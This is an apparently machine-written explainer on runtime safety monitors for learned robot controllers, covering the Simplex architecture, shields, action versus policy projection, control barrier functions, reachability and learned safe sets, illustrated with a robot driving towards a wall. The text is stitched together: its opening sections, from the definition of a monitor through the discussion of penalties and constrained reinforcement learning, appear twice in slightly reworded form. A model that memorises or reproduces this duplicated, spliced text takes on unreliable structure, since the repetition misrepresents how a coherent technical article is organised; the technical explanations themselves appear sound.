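# Runtime safety monitors for learned robot controllers and their combination with interpretable reinforcement learning

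## What a runtime safety monitor does, and the two meanings of projection

A runtime safety monitor is a program that checks each action a robot's controller proposes before the motors carry it out. If the action could lead to a state where a crash is unavoidable, the monitor replaces it with a safe one. Engineers add monitors mainly when they cannot verify the controller itself, usually because a computer learned it by trial and error. Most learned controllers are neural networks with thousands or millions of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell from the parameters how the robot will behave in a situation that the tests missed. A monitor can be small enough to analyse mathematically. Another line of work turns the learned controller into something short enough to read, such as a program of a few lines or a decision tree.

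### A robot, a wall and a control loop

A simple robot can show most of the ideas. Suppose a wheeled robot drives straight towards a wall. The gap to the wall is d metres and the speed is v metres per second. Every 0.1 seconds the robot's computer chooses an acceleration a, from −2 m/s² (hard braking) to +1 m/s², and the motors hold it until the next choice. The robot must never touch the wall, so d has to stay above zero at all times, including between choices.

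The pair (d, v) is the robot's *state*: everything about the robot and its surroundings that matters for what happens next. The acceleration is the *action*. A *policy* is the rule that maps the state to an action, and it can be one line long ("brake when the gap is under 2 metres") or a large neural network. School physics gives the state one control period later, as long as the robot does not come to a stop within the period:

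d_next = d − 0.1·v − 0.005·a

v_next = v + 0.1·a

Full acceleration reduces the gap from 3 metres to 2.895 metres and raises the speed from 1 m/s to 1.1 m/s.

*Reinforcement learning* finds a policy by trial and error. After every action, the learning algorithm receives a *reward*, a number that the designers use to score that step. For the wall robot, the reward might be one point per metre covered. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, usually with later rewards counting for less. The algorithm keeps adjusting the policy to raise the expected return, which is the average over all possible runs.

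Without a monitor, the sensors measure the state, the policy turns it into an action, the motors execute the action, and the cycle starts again. The monitor goes into the gap between policy and motors:

sensors → policy → monitor → motors → (0.1 seconds later) sensors

At each step the monitor receives the state and the proposed action. If the action passes the monitor's check, it goes to the motors unchanged; otherwise a substitute goes in its place. The monitor and the mechanism that supplies the substitute together form a *safety filter*. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), gives such a filter two aims in strict order: keep the system within its safety constraints and, subject to that, keep the executed action as close as possible to the desired one.

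The filter does not depend on the policy's internals, so a team can retrain the network every week without redoing the safety analysis. Safety then rests entirely on the check, which is harder than the rule "do not touch the wall" suggests. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car satisfies the rule because it has not hit anything, but no action can prevent the crash. A useful monitor has to block actions well before the rule is broken, which requires a way to identify the states from which a collision can still be avoided.

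### Why a penalty or a budget does not rule out a crash

If a policy has no monitor and is trained to avoid crashes only by a penalty in its reward, the highest average reward can still come from behaviour that sometimes crashes. Suppose that braking late earns one point more per run than braking early, but causes a crash once in 1,000 runs. With a penalty of 100 points per crash, late braking gains 1 point and loses 0.1 on average, so an algorithm that maximises the average should choose it. A penalty of 10,000 points would make early braking better, but a slightly more careful form of late braking that crashes once in 100,000 runs would again lose only 0.1 points on average. Whatever the finite penalty, a risky habit that earns extra reward is still favoured if it crashes rarely enough.

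Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) write in *SB-TRPO* that penalty-based methods often produce unsafe policies when the penalty is small and overcautious policies that fail to finish the task when it is large, and that the results depend heavily on tuning. A learning algorithm also learns about the penalty by incurring it, which on a real robot means crashing.

*Constrained reinforcement learning* gives each step a separate reward and cost, where the cost is zero when nothing bad happens. The algorithm maximises expected return while keeping the expected total cost of a run below a limit. Many of these algorithms still use a penalty internally, but they adjust its weight automatically, raising it while the average cost is over the limit. This is an improvement for problems such as battery use or wear, where Wagner and colleagues consider it appropriate. It helps much less with crashes, because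 the limit applies to the average over runs.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost of 10 is well within a budget of 25, but one run in ten reaches four times that budget. To look for this pattern in practice, they ran the trained policies of five standard algorithms for 100 episodes each on a simulated navigation task, where the cost is roughly the number of time steps spent in violation. Only one algorithm had a mean cost under 25. Its mean was 19, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139. It also barely did the task, with a return of 2.9 compared with about 25 for three of the algorithms that exceeded the budget.

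Tightening the constraints did not fix this. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter methods, some aimed directly at the worst episodes. On this kind of task, the return fell towards zero before the worst tenth of episodes came within budget. I would not generalize from this result, because on simulated running robots with a speed limit, several methods controlled the worst episodes without sacrificing the return.

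## What a runtime safety monitor does, and the two meanings of projection

A runtime safety monitor is a program that checks each action a robot's controller proposes before the motors carry it out. If the action could lead to a state where a crash is unavoidable, the monitor replaces it with a safe one. Engineers add monitors mainly when they cannot verify the controller itself, usually because a computer learned it by trial and error. Most such controllers are neural networks with thousands or millions of numerical parameters, and nobody can predict by reading them how the robot will behave in a situation that the tests missed. A monitor can be small enough to analyse mathematically. Another approach is to turn the learned controller into something short enough to read, such as a program of a few lines or a decision tree.

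### A robot, a wall and a control loop

A wheeled robot driving straight towards a wall is enough to illustrate most of the ideas. It is d metres from the wall and moves at v metres per second. Every 0.1 seconds, its computer chooses an acceleration a between −2 m/s² (hard braking) and +1 m/s², and the motors hold it until the next choice. The robot must never touch the wall, so d must stay above zero at all times, including between choices.

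The pair (d, v) is the robot's *state*: everything about the robot and its surroundings that matters for what happens next. The acceleration is the *action*. A *policy* is the rule that maps the state to an action, and it can be one line long ("brake when the gap is under 2 metres") or a large neural network. School physics gives the state one control period later, as long as the robot does not come to a stop within the period:

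d_next = d − 0.1·v − 0.005·a

v_next = v + 0.1·a

Full acceleration from a gap of 3 metres and a speed of 1 m/s leads to a gap of 2.895 metres and a speed of 1.1 m/s.

*Reinforcement learning* finds a policy by trial and error. After every action, the learning algorithm receives a *reward*, a number the designers use to rate that step. For the wall robot, it might be a point for each metre covered. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, with later rewards usually counting for less. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the average over all possible runs.

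Without a monitor, the sensors measure the state, the policy turns it into an action, the motors execute the action, and the cycle starts again. The monitor goes into the gap between policy and motors:

sensors → policy → monitor → motors → (0.1 seconds later) sensors

At each step the monitor receives the state and the proposed action. If the action passes the check, it goes to the motors unchanged. If it fails, a substitute goes instead. A monitor together with its means of substitution is called a *safety filter*. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) says that such a filter should first keep the system within its safety constraints and, subject to that, keep the executed action as close as possible to the desired one.

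The filter works without access to the policy's internals, so a team can retrain the network every week without redoing the safety analysis. But safety then depends entirely on the check, which is harder to get right than the rule "do not touch the wall" suggests. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car satisfies the rule because it has not hit anything, but no action can prevent a crash. A useful monitor therefore has to reject actions well before the robot breaks the rule, which requires a way to identify the states from which the robot can still avoid breaking it.

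### Why a penalty or a budget does not rule out a crash

Subtracting points from the reward for each crash can teach a policy to be more careful without a monitor, but with any finite penalty, a risky habit that earns extra reward still raises the average if it causes crashes rarely enough. Suppose that braking late earns one point more per run than braking early but causes a crash once in 1,000 runs. With a penalty of 100 points per crash, late braking gains 1 point per run and loses 0.1 points on average, so an algorithm that maximises the average should choose it. A penalty of 10,000 points raises the average loss to 10 points, so the algorithm should brake early instead. But if a more careful form of late braking earns the same extra point and crashes only once in 100,000 runs, the average loss is again 0.1 points, and the algorithm should choose it.

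Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) report in *SB-TRPO* that penalty-based methods often produce unsafe policies when the penalty is small and overcautious ones that fail to finish the task when it is large, and that the results depend heavily on tuning. A learning algorithm also learns to avoid a penalty by incurring it, which on a real robot means crashing.

*Constrained reinforcement learning* keeps the two quantities separate. Each step has a reward and a cost, which is zero when nothing bad happens, and the algorithm maximises expected return while keeping the expected total cost of a run below a limit. Many of these algorithms still use a penalty internally, but adjust its weight automatically, raising it while the average cost is over the limit. Wagner and colleagues consider this formulation appropriate for things like battery use or wear. It is much less effective at preventing crashes,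 because the limit applies to an average.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 out of 100 runs and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost of 10 is well within a budget of 25, but one run in ten has a cost of four times the budget. To look for this pattern in practice, they ran the trained policies of five standard algorithms for 100 episodes each on a simulated navigation task, where the cost is roughly the number of time steps spent in violation. Only one algorithm had a mean cost under 25. Its mean was 19, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139. It had also nearly stopped doing the task, with a return of 2.9, compared with about 25 for three of the algorithms that exceeded the budget.

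Tightening the constraints did not fix this. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter methods, some aimed directly at the worst episodes, but on this kind of task the return collapsed before the worst tenth of episodes came within budget. On simulated running robots with a speed limit, several methods did bring the worst episodes under control without giving up the return. Even there, a budget of 25 permits some violations by design.

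The safety theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, with high probability, the *expected* cost stays within budget for every policy the algorithm selects. It does not guarantee that any individual run will stay within budget.

A *hard constraint* has no budget. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, write it as a condition on the entire run:

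Pr[ s_t is not in F, for all t ] = 1

Here s_t is the state at step t and F is the set of failure states. For the wall robot, F contains every state with d ≤ 0. The condition must hold at every step of every run, so a single crash violates it, however many other runs are free of crashes.

On paper this amounts to an expected-cost budget of zero. Costs are never negative, so an average of zero means there are no violations. But training towards a zero budget does not guarantee that the policy will meet it. Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their algorithm converges to zero cost in finite problems where a zero-cost policy exists. They prove only local improvements for the version that runs on a computer. Testing does not provide a guarantee either, at least not without many runs. A policy that crashes in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 test runs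 without a crash.

A safety filter enforces the hard constraint outside the learning algorithm by checking each action, so the policy can still be optimized for a high average return. Any guarantee comes from this check and is only as reliable as the model of the robot it uses.

### From factory software to learned controllers

The idea of putting a simple, trusted component in charge of a complex, untrusted one predates learned robot controllers. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) presented the Simplex architecture in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. This design, from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, lets a plant replace its control software while the plant is running. They complained that factories and the military kept outdated software because a bad update could be ruinous. In one of their anecdotes, a research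 department's better process never reached the factory floor because the last attempt to change the code had stopped production.

The standard safeguard at the time was to run copies of the same software on several computers and follow the majority, which made upgrades close to impossible. If a minority of the computers has the new version, the others outvote it, however good it is, but if the majority has it and it contains a bug, the system fails. Under Simplex, controllers must all meet the same requirements but need not agree with each other. A trusted safety unit sits between the new software and the rest of the system, and can hold the system in a safe state if the new software malfunctions. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this on a computer balancing an upside-down pendulum. They invited audience members to edit the control program while it ran and add any bugs they liked, and reported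 that the changes could improve the balancing but not degrade it.

Sha's later position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with two sorting programs. One is fast but nobody can verify it, and the other is slow but has been proved correct. The system runs the fast program with a time limit and allows it only to rearrange the items. If the program finishes in time, the system checks that the list is in order, which is quick. If the program is late or the list is out of order, the system uses the slow program. The result is always correct and usually fast.

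Robots lack such a check, since nobody can say whether an acceleration of +0.4 m/s² is "correct". Sha proposes checking the resulting state instead. If the command might take the system outside the region that the simple controller can handle, the monitor rejects it; otherwise, the monitor accepts it. The Boeing 777 similarly has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one whose control laws come from the much older 747. The scheme works only if faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part and the simple part gets its computing time. For example, a monitor that shares a processor with a large neural network may miss its 0.1-second deadline and fail to block an unsafe command in time.

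The untrusted controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system that the US Air Force had begun fitting in 2014 detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues open their tutorial with this rescue because the same arrangement works when the untrusted controller is a learned policy.

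*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) presented an influential version for reinforcement learning, adopting the idea of a *shield* from earlier work by Bloem and others. The shield is a program computed in advance from a formal safety specification and a coarse model of the surroundings. It can act after the learner, correcting unsafe actions, or before it, providing a list of safe actions to choose from. It also works during training, so the learner can learn without having to crash. In later work, Oh and colleagues reserve "shield" for methods that compute with a finite-state simplification of the world and use "safety filter" for those that work directly with continuous quantities such as gap and speed, while other authors treat the terms as near synonyms.

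The architecture has changed very little. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for vehicles and robots that use large language and vision models. Its bottom layer is still Simplex, with a learned controller, a monitor, and a verified controller to take over.

### Action projection and policy projection

In geometry, projecting a point onto a set means moving it to the closest point in the set. Work on safe robot learning uses "projection" for two quite different operations.

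*Action projection* happens while the robot is driving and concerns a single action. Suppose that in the current state every acceleration from −2 to −0.5 m/s² is safe, and the policy proposes +0.3. The closest safe value is −0.5, so the filter sends −0.5 to the motors. In symbols, the filter looks for the action a that

minimises ‖a − a_proposed‖², with a in the safe action set.

A Simplex-style filter corrects actions differently. It would reject +0.3 and let the trusted controller brake, perhaps at the full −2. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares filters of both kinds. One uses a control barrier function, a formula that turns the safety condition into a limit on the action, to compute the closest admissible action. The others run either the original policy or the backup.

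*Policy projection* happens during training and applies to the whole policy. The set is now a class of policies that people can read, and the closest member is the one that behaves most like the neural network. For example, suppose a network controls the wall robot and the readable class contains only straight-line rules of the form a = k·d + m. At a speed of 1 m/s, the network might give the accelerations in the middle column below. The least-squares line through them is a = 0.92·d − 2.7.

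| Gap (m) | Network (m/s²) | Projected rule (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.8 | −1.78 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −0.86 |
| 3 | +0.2 | +0.06 |
| 4 | +0.9 | +0.98 |

The readable class can be richer than this and consist of decision trees or short programs. REVEL, a learning method that combines a monitor with policy projection, alternates between a network and a readable policy. The term "projection" is also used in constrained reinforcement learning, where the goal is not readability. Wagner and colleagues describe an algorithm called FOCOPS that first computes an improved policy, whether or not the network can represent it, and then projects that policy onto those the network can represent.

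Action projection does not make the network easier to read, and policy projection does not guarantee that the robot will avoid the wall. The small rule in the table, for example, does not include the speed v, so it prescribes the same acceleration at 3 m/s as at 1 m/s. If the robot started 3 metres from the wall at 3 m/s, the rule would drive it into the wall, although braking hard at once would have stopped it in time. A reader can see that speed is missing from the formula, but could miss the same mistake among the network's thousands of parameters.

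## From a safety rule to a set of safe states

People write safety rules as sentences, such as "do not touch the wall". For a monitor to use a rule, someone has to translate it into a condition on quantities that the robot measures, which a computer can evaluate within one control period. This condition usually describes only the accident, so a second calculation has to find the states from which the robot can still avoid it.

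### Variables, units and margins

For the wall robot, the rule becomes an inequality in the gap d, but an engineer still has to decide what d measures. If the distance sensor sits 10 centimetres behind the front bumper, the bumper hits the wall while the sensor still reads 10 centimetres, so requiring a positive reading doesn't prevent a crash. If the reading can also be off by up to 3 centimetres, the engineer can measure d from the bumper to an imaginary line 5 centimetres in front of the wall, and require d ≥ 0. The robot may then stop exactly on the line, and only a negative d counts as a failure.

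Units are another source of mistakes. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) design an adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a chosen speed but slows it down behind slower traffic. They start from the rule of thumb that the distance in metres to the car in front should be at least half the speed in km/h, which is about 40 metres at 79 km/h. A controller that works in metres per second needs the condition D ≥ 1.8·v instead, where D is the distance and v is the speed, because 1 m/s is 3.6 km/h. If a programmer forgot the conversion and used D ≥ 0.5·v, the car would follow at 11 metres at the same speed.

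### Rules about a sequence of states

A monitor can check d ≥ 0 from a single state. The rule "stop within 2 seconds of an alarm" is different, because a robot moving at 1 m/s may or may not be breaking it, depending on when the alarm sounded. Engineers write such rules in *temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. *Signal temporal logic* is a version for measured quantities such as gap and speed. Its main operators are "always", "eventually" and "until", each with a time interval. Counted in control periods of 0.1 seconds, the wall rule for a one-minute run and the alarm rule are

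always[0, 600] (d ≥ 0)

always[0, 600] (alarm → eventually[0, 20] (v = 0))

The logic also gives each run a score, called its *robustness*, which is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if the run breaks it. For an "always" rule, the score is the lowest value in the interval, and for an "eventually" rule, it is the highest. A run whose smallest gap to the wall is 0.4 metres scores 0.4 on the wall rule.

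To enforce the alarm rule at every step, an engineer can add a timer to the state. The rule is then a condition on a single state again, requiring v to be zero once the timer reaches 2 seconds. Complicated rules need more variables like this to track the past, and each one makes the safe states harder to compute.

The English sentence may also have more than one meaning. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". If "while avoiding A" applies only to "reach C", the robot may drive through A on its way to B. If it applies to the whole sentence, the robot must stay out of A in either case. Most translation programs choose one reading, so the robot can follow the formula perfectly and still do something its user did not want. The paper's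 program outputs each plausible formula with a score, so the user can compare the resulting routes before the robot moves.

*Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes a stricter approach for robots that run on the software framework ROS2. Engineers write their requirements in a restricted form of English in which each sentence has exactly one meaning. One tool translates the sentences into temporal logic, and others turn the resulting formulas into monitor code. Generating the code is meant to avoid the errors that hand-written monitors can contain, because an error in the monitor endangers the whole mission.

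### Compiling laboratory rules: LabGuard

Many existing safety rules are in manuals that their authors wrote for people. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, built a system that turns such rules into runtime checks for laboratory robots. A language model first translates each rule into a record with six fields. For hydrochloric acid, the rule "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations" becomes:

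| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type of constraint | chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions it applies to | pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | the destination container must not already contain an incompatible substance |
| Severity | high |
| Response | block |

A compiler then uses the type to select a check from a fixed library and fills in the substances and limits. It rejects any record it cannot turn into a working check. While the robot is running, the monitor keeps a list of what each container holds, runs the checks that apply to the proposed action, and passes, modifies or blocks the action. The language model is not used at this stage, so its speed and unpredictability do not affect the control loop, but its earlier translation errors still do because they are already in the checks.

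To train the translator, Yang and colleagues collected 203 rules from safety manuals, hazard statements, a chemical reference and their own experts, and expanded them to 812 examples by paraphrasing. They tested the translator on rules from a type of source left out of training. It was fairly good at identifying the actions a rule applies to, with an F1 score of 79.4 out of 100 (F1 penalises both missed and spurious labels). However, it reproduced the exact condition for only 23% of the rules.

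In the main result, unsafe events occurred in 39.5% of simulated episodes when an untuned language model translated the safety rules, and in 23.8% when the full trained system translated them. The robots had monitors in both cases, so the drop does not measure the effect of adding a monitor. Simple text-pattern matching also did better than the untuned model, at 34.2%.

A separate test used 100 scripted scenarios, 70 of them unsafe. Monitors from the trained translator caught 41 of the 70. With perfect, human-checked records, the monitors caught 54, which suggests that translation errors caused 13 of the misses. The other 16 misses involved hazards the library had no check for, such as a heat-producing reaction, so better translation would not prevent them.

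Yang and colleagues also tested the complete safety layer in a simulated pouring task they designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. Violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per episode, and the success rate rose from 10% to 40%. But the layer includes a filter for joint and speed limits that is unrelated to the written rules, and this filter alone reduced violations to 0.9. All the experiments were in simulation.

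### How an incomplete rule marks an unsafe state as safe

The 16 missed scenarios illustrate a general problem with monitors, which treat every state as safe unless a rule excludes it. Suppose the wall robot picks up a crate that sticks out 30 centimetres beyond the bumper. The program works correctly, but its rule doesn't account for the load, so the monitor still measures from the bumper. At d = 0.2 its check passes, although the crate has already hit the wall.

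Low and Kumar (2025) point out in *TraCeS* that writing a complete constraint requires anticipating every possible unsafe behaviour. They propose instead learning the constraint from a small number of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

A rule can also become incomplete later if the robot is damaged or its surroundings change. In *Reinforcement Learning With Imperfect Safety Constraints*, Ro, Lüttgen and Wolter (2022) call the states that such a rule misses "hidden unsafe states". They gave a simulated pendulum an imperfect monitor and trained a second component alongside the controller to estimate which states were unsafe despite passing the monitor's check. This component reduced violations by 37%. It is useful during training but does not guarantee safety, because Ro and colleagues had not yet found a way to ensure that the learned estimate covers all unsafe states.

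### Why "not yet in collision" is too weak

Even a complete description of the accident is not enough for a moving robot, because the accident may already be unavoidable, as with the speeding car two feet from a wall. LabGuard can leave its chemical checks until the arm is about to pour, because the arm can still hold off. The wall robot at d = 0.9 m and v = 2 m/s satisfies d ≥ 0, but braking at 2 m/s², it needs 1 metre to stop. Even if the monitor brakes immediately, the robot will cross the line at about 0.6 m/s and hit the wall a moment later.

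The monitor should therefore check whether the robot is in a *safe set*. This is a set of states that contains no violations and in which some available control can keep the robot forever. In symbols, if f(x, u) is the state that follows when the robot takes action u in state x, then a set S without violations is safe if

for every x in S there is an allowed u such that f(x, u) is also in S.

In every state in S, at least one action keeps the robot in S, so a robot that starts in S can stay there by choosing such an action at each step. Control engineers call this property *control invariance*. Other actions in those states may still be unsafe.

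For the wall robot, the set follows from the braking distance. A robot that brakes at a constant rate b stops after v²/(2b) metres. With b = 2 this is v²/4, so the room left over after an emergency stop is

h = d − v²/4

and the safe set contains the states with h ≥ 0. At d = 1.5 and v = 2, h = 1.5 − 4/4 = 0.5. If the robot braked fully from there, it would stop half a metre before the line.

The equations of motion confirm that the set is control invariant. During one period of full braking, the speed falls by 0.2 and the gap becomes d − 0.1·v + 0.01. Putting both into the formula gives

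h_next = (d − 0.1·v + 0.01) − (v − 0.2)²/4 = d − v²/4 = h

Full braking therefore leaves h unchanged, so a robot with h ≥ 0 can always keep h nonnegative. If the robot stops partway through a period, its brakes hold it still and h still does not change. No safe set can be larger than this one, because from any state with negative h, even full braking cannot stop the robot in time.

### Control barrier functions

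The function h in this example is a *control barrier function*. Such a function is non-negative exactly on the safe set, and in every state of the set some allowed action satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is any strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, and the simplest choice is α(h) = γ·h with a positive constant γ. The condition limits how fast h may fall. Far inside the set, h is large and may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of decrease also approaches zero, so the robot cannot cross the boundary. A filter can use the same inequality to determine which actions to let through.

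Ames and colleagues introduced this form because earlier conditions were too strict. Those conditions required dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the set, so that h could never fall. The wall robot shows how bad this would be. Its h changes at the rate

dh/dt = −v·(1 + a/2)

For a moving robot this is negative unless a = −2, so the old condition would require full braking whenever the robot moved, even with the wall a kilometre away. The new condition lets it drive normally and brake later. Full braking makes dh/dt zero, which satisfies the new condition in every safe state, so h qualifies as a control barrier function.

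The gap d alone does not qualify. Its rate of change is −v, which does not contain the acceleration, so a robot that is still moving when it reaches d = 0 has no action that satisfies the condition.

### Computing the set for harder robots

The wall robot has two state variables, and a formula from school physics gives its braking distance. An arm with six joints has twelve variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and moving one joint changes the forces on the others. Its safe set can rarely be written as a formula. Methods for finding the safe set differ in how much work they require before the robot runs, how much computing they require while it runs, and whether the result comes with a proof.

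Engineers can sometimes derive a barrier function by hand. For a lane-keeping system, Ames and colleagues wanted a car's centre to stay within 0.9 metres of the middle of the lane. Their function is the distance left to that boundary minus the sideways braking distance, which is the wall robot's formula applied to sideways motion. Such a function takes almost no time to evaluate, but deriving it requires expertise. The usual mistake is to forget that the motors and brakes have limits.

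The cruise-control rule D ≥ 1.8·v has this flaw. In simulation it kept the car at the required distance, but the controller exceeded typical comfort limits on acceleration because the formula did not include them. Ames and colleagues therefore derived new barrier functions that include the force limits. The wall robot could not keep to the 1.8·v rule at higher speeds. To stay on the boundary d = 1.8·v, it has to slow down at v/1.8 m/s², which is more than its brakes can deliver above 3.6 m/s.

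Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, describe a standard recipe for constraints that the action affects only indirectly, as with the gap. The recipe adds a second condition that keeps the first from falling too fast. In the simplest version for the wall robot, d ≥ 0 leads to

−v + k·d ≥ 0

for some positive constant k, which is a speed limit that tightens as the wall gets closer. This has the same form as the cruise-control rule, with k = 1/1.8, and the same trouble with weak brakes. Garg and colleagues list such limits, along with indirect constraints and uncertain models, among the main reasons why valid barrier functions are hard to find.

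Polynomial optimisation automates part of the search. An engineer chooses a form for h, such as a polynomial of degree 4, and a computer looks for coefficients that satisfy the barrier condition everywhere. To prove that an expression is never negative, the solver tries to write it as a sum of squares, as in x² − 2x + 2 = (x − 1)² + 1. The method needs equations of motion that are polynomial or close to polynomial, and the problem grows quickly with the number of variables. A polynomial of degree 4 has 15 coefficients for two variables and 1,820 for twelve.

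*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* finds the unsafe states by working backwards from a collision. For the wall robot, the calculation starts with the states where d is negative. It then adds every state from which every action leads to a negative d within one period, then within two periods, and so on. At a speed of 2 m/s, the unsafe region covers gaps below 0.19 metres after one step, below 0.36 metres after two and below 1 metre after ten. By then a braking robot has stopped, so the region stops growing. The remaining states are those with d ≥ v²/4, and the calculation finds them without using that formula as an input.

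The continuous version solves a partial differential equation. It can also account for wind or an uneven floor by including an opponent that always pushes the robot in the worst direction. The standard method scales poorly because it stores a value at every point of a grid over the state space. With 100 values per variable, the wall robot needs 10,000 points and the six-joint arm needs 10²⁴.

Another option, *model predictive shielding*, avoids computing the large set in advance. The computer simulates the learned policy's next action followed by a backup plan, such as full braking. If the simulated robot reaches a small set of states known to be safe, such as standing still in front of the line, the real robot takes the action. Otherwise it follows the backup. The review *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari et al., 2026) notes that nobody has to prove beforehand that the backup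 works, since the simulation checks it at each step. The equations of motion do not need to be smooth either, which helps with robots that make and break contact with the ground.

This check may require a long simulation in every control period. The backup also determines how much freedom the learned policy has. A backup that braked at only 1 m/s² would need 2 metres to stop from 2 m/s, so it could not handle the state d = 1.5, v = 2, from which full braking stops the robot with half a metre to spare. If the learned policy does not account for the check, the backup may take over so often that the robot gets little done.

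*Model predictive control* also looks ahead, but it optimises the whole plan. At each step the controller plans the next N actions, carries out the first, and plans again. Each plan has to end in a safe set, because a plan that looks good for N steps could otherwise leave the robot in a state from which it can't stay safe. The easiest choice is to make every plan end at a standstill. With a plan of five periods, or half a second, the wall robot could then never drive faster than 1 m/s, even 100 metres from the wall, because its brakes can remove only 1 m/s in that time.

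### Learning the safe set

A neural network can replace the grid when there are too many variables. Lunardi and colleagues used one for a robot arm. For random joint positions and directions of movement, an optimisation program found the highest speed from which the arm could still stop within 45 steps without hitting anything. The network learned to predict this speed from the position and direction. For the wall robot, the network would have to learn the curve v = 2√d.

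For four moving joints, Lunardi and colleagues used 600,000 such examples and needed about 10 hours on a 32-core computer. A set for five joints and a different obstacle took 1.2 million examples and about 72 hours. The trained network is fast enough to use inside the control loop, but it is only an approximation, so they reduced the predicted speed limit by a percentage to allow for errors. They cite other learned methods that handle up to 16 state variables, but say that none offers a formal guarantee. Methods exist for proving a network correct after training, but they scale badly.

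Shrinking an approximate safe set does not necessarily repair it, because a subset of a control invariant set may not be control invariant. Suppose the network learns the wall robot's set correctly except that it leaves out all speeds between 0.9 and 1.1 m/s. The robot can stop in time from every state in the learned set. But a robot at 1.2 m/s with h = 0 has to brake fully, which takes it to 1.0 m/s and out of the learned set. One step later, at 0.8 m/s, it is back in. The learned set is not control invariant, even though the robot was never in danger.

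### Sets that the robot may leave for a while

Lunardi and colleagues define a hierarchy of larger classes that tolerate such gaps. The robot may leave the set for a limited number of steps, as long as it can return without breaking a constraint. To measure how closely their two learned sets met each definition, they took 100,000 states near each set's boundary, where failures are most likely, and counted how often a solver failed to find the required path. Paths could be at most N = 45 steps long.

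| Class | What must be possible | Failures, four joints | Failures, five joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control invariant | From every state in the set, be in it at the next step | 0.91% | 0.72% |
| Up-to-N-step | From every state in the set, be in it after K steps, with the same K ≤ N for all states | 0.69% | 0.56% |
| Within-N-step | From every state in the set, be in it again after at most N steps | 0.62% | 0.52% |
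| Back-and-forth-N-step | From every state that can reach the set in k steps, for some fixed k < N, also reach it in exactly N | 0.031% | 0.079% |
| Back-and-forth-within-N-step | From every state that can reach the set in k steps, for some fixed k < N, also reach it in a larger number of steps, up to N | 0.02% | 0.071% |

The wall robot's faulty set shows why the second and third classes differ. The robot can always return to the set within two steps, but not always after *exactly* two, because two periods of full braking from 1.4 m/s leave it at 1.0 m/s, which is in the gap. In an earlier paper, some of the same researchers claimed that the within-N-step property was enough for one of their controllers. They now correct this and require the same number of steps for every state.

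The last two classes suit a controller that always has a plan for reaching the set. When only k steps of the plan remain, the definition ensures that a longer plan exists, so the controller can keep renewing its plan.

With a control invariant set, a monitor only has to check that the next state is in the set, because another safe action always exists from there. With the larger classes, which relax invariance, the robot can be safe outside the set, but only if the controller has stored a plan for getting back and can follow it. In one of the three control schemes that Lunardi and colleagues analyse, the robot may have to follow an old plan for up to N steps without correcting it. At their time step of 5 milliseconds, 45 steps take almost a quarter of a second, during which a person could move into the robot's path.

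This suits predictive controllers, which already make plans, better than a simple filter that checks one action from a learned policy. Lunardi and colleagues leave filtering learned policies with their method to future work.

The larger classes are also no easier to compute exactly. The failure rates in the table are low but not zero, so the theorems, which assume that every state in the set passes, do not strictly apply to the learned sets. As a further precaution, the controllers have an abort procedure that computes a way to bring the arm to a standstill. Its guarantee holds only if the arm can stop in time from every state in the learned set, and the network does not guarantee that either.

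The researchers also tried one of the controllers on a real six-joint arm that followed a box in a person's hand, and the arm broke no constraints. However, because of friction in the joints, they planned each step from the controller's predictions instead of measurements of the arm, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the method handles feedback from a real robot.

### A small set or a large one

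A small safe set is usually easier to prove correct, but it makes the filter reject actions that would have been harmless. In the extreme case, the set contains only the states in which the robot stands still. The proof is then simple because a robot that is standing still can remain still, but a robot confined to that set can never move.

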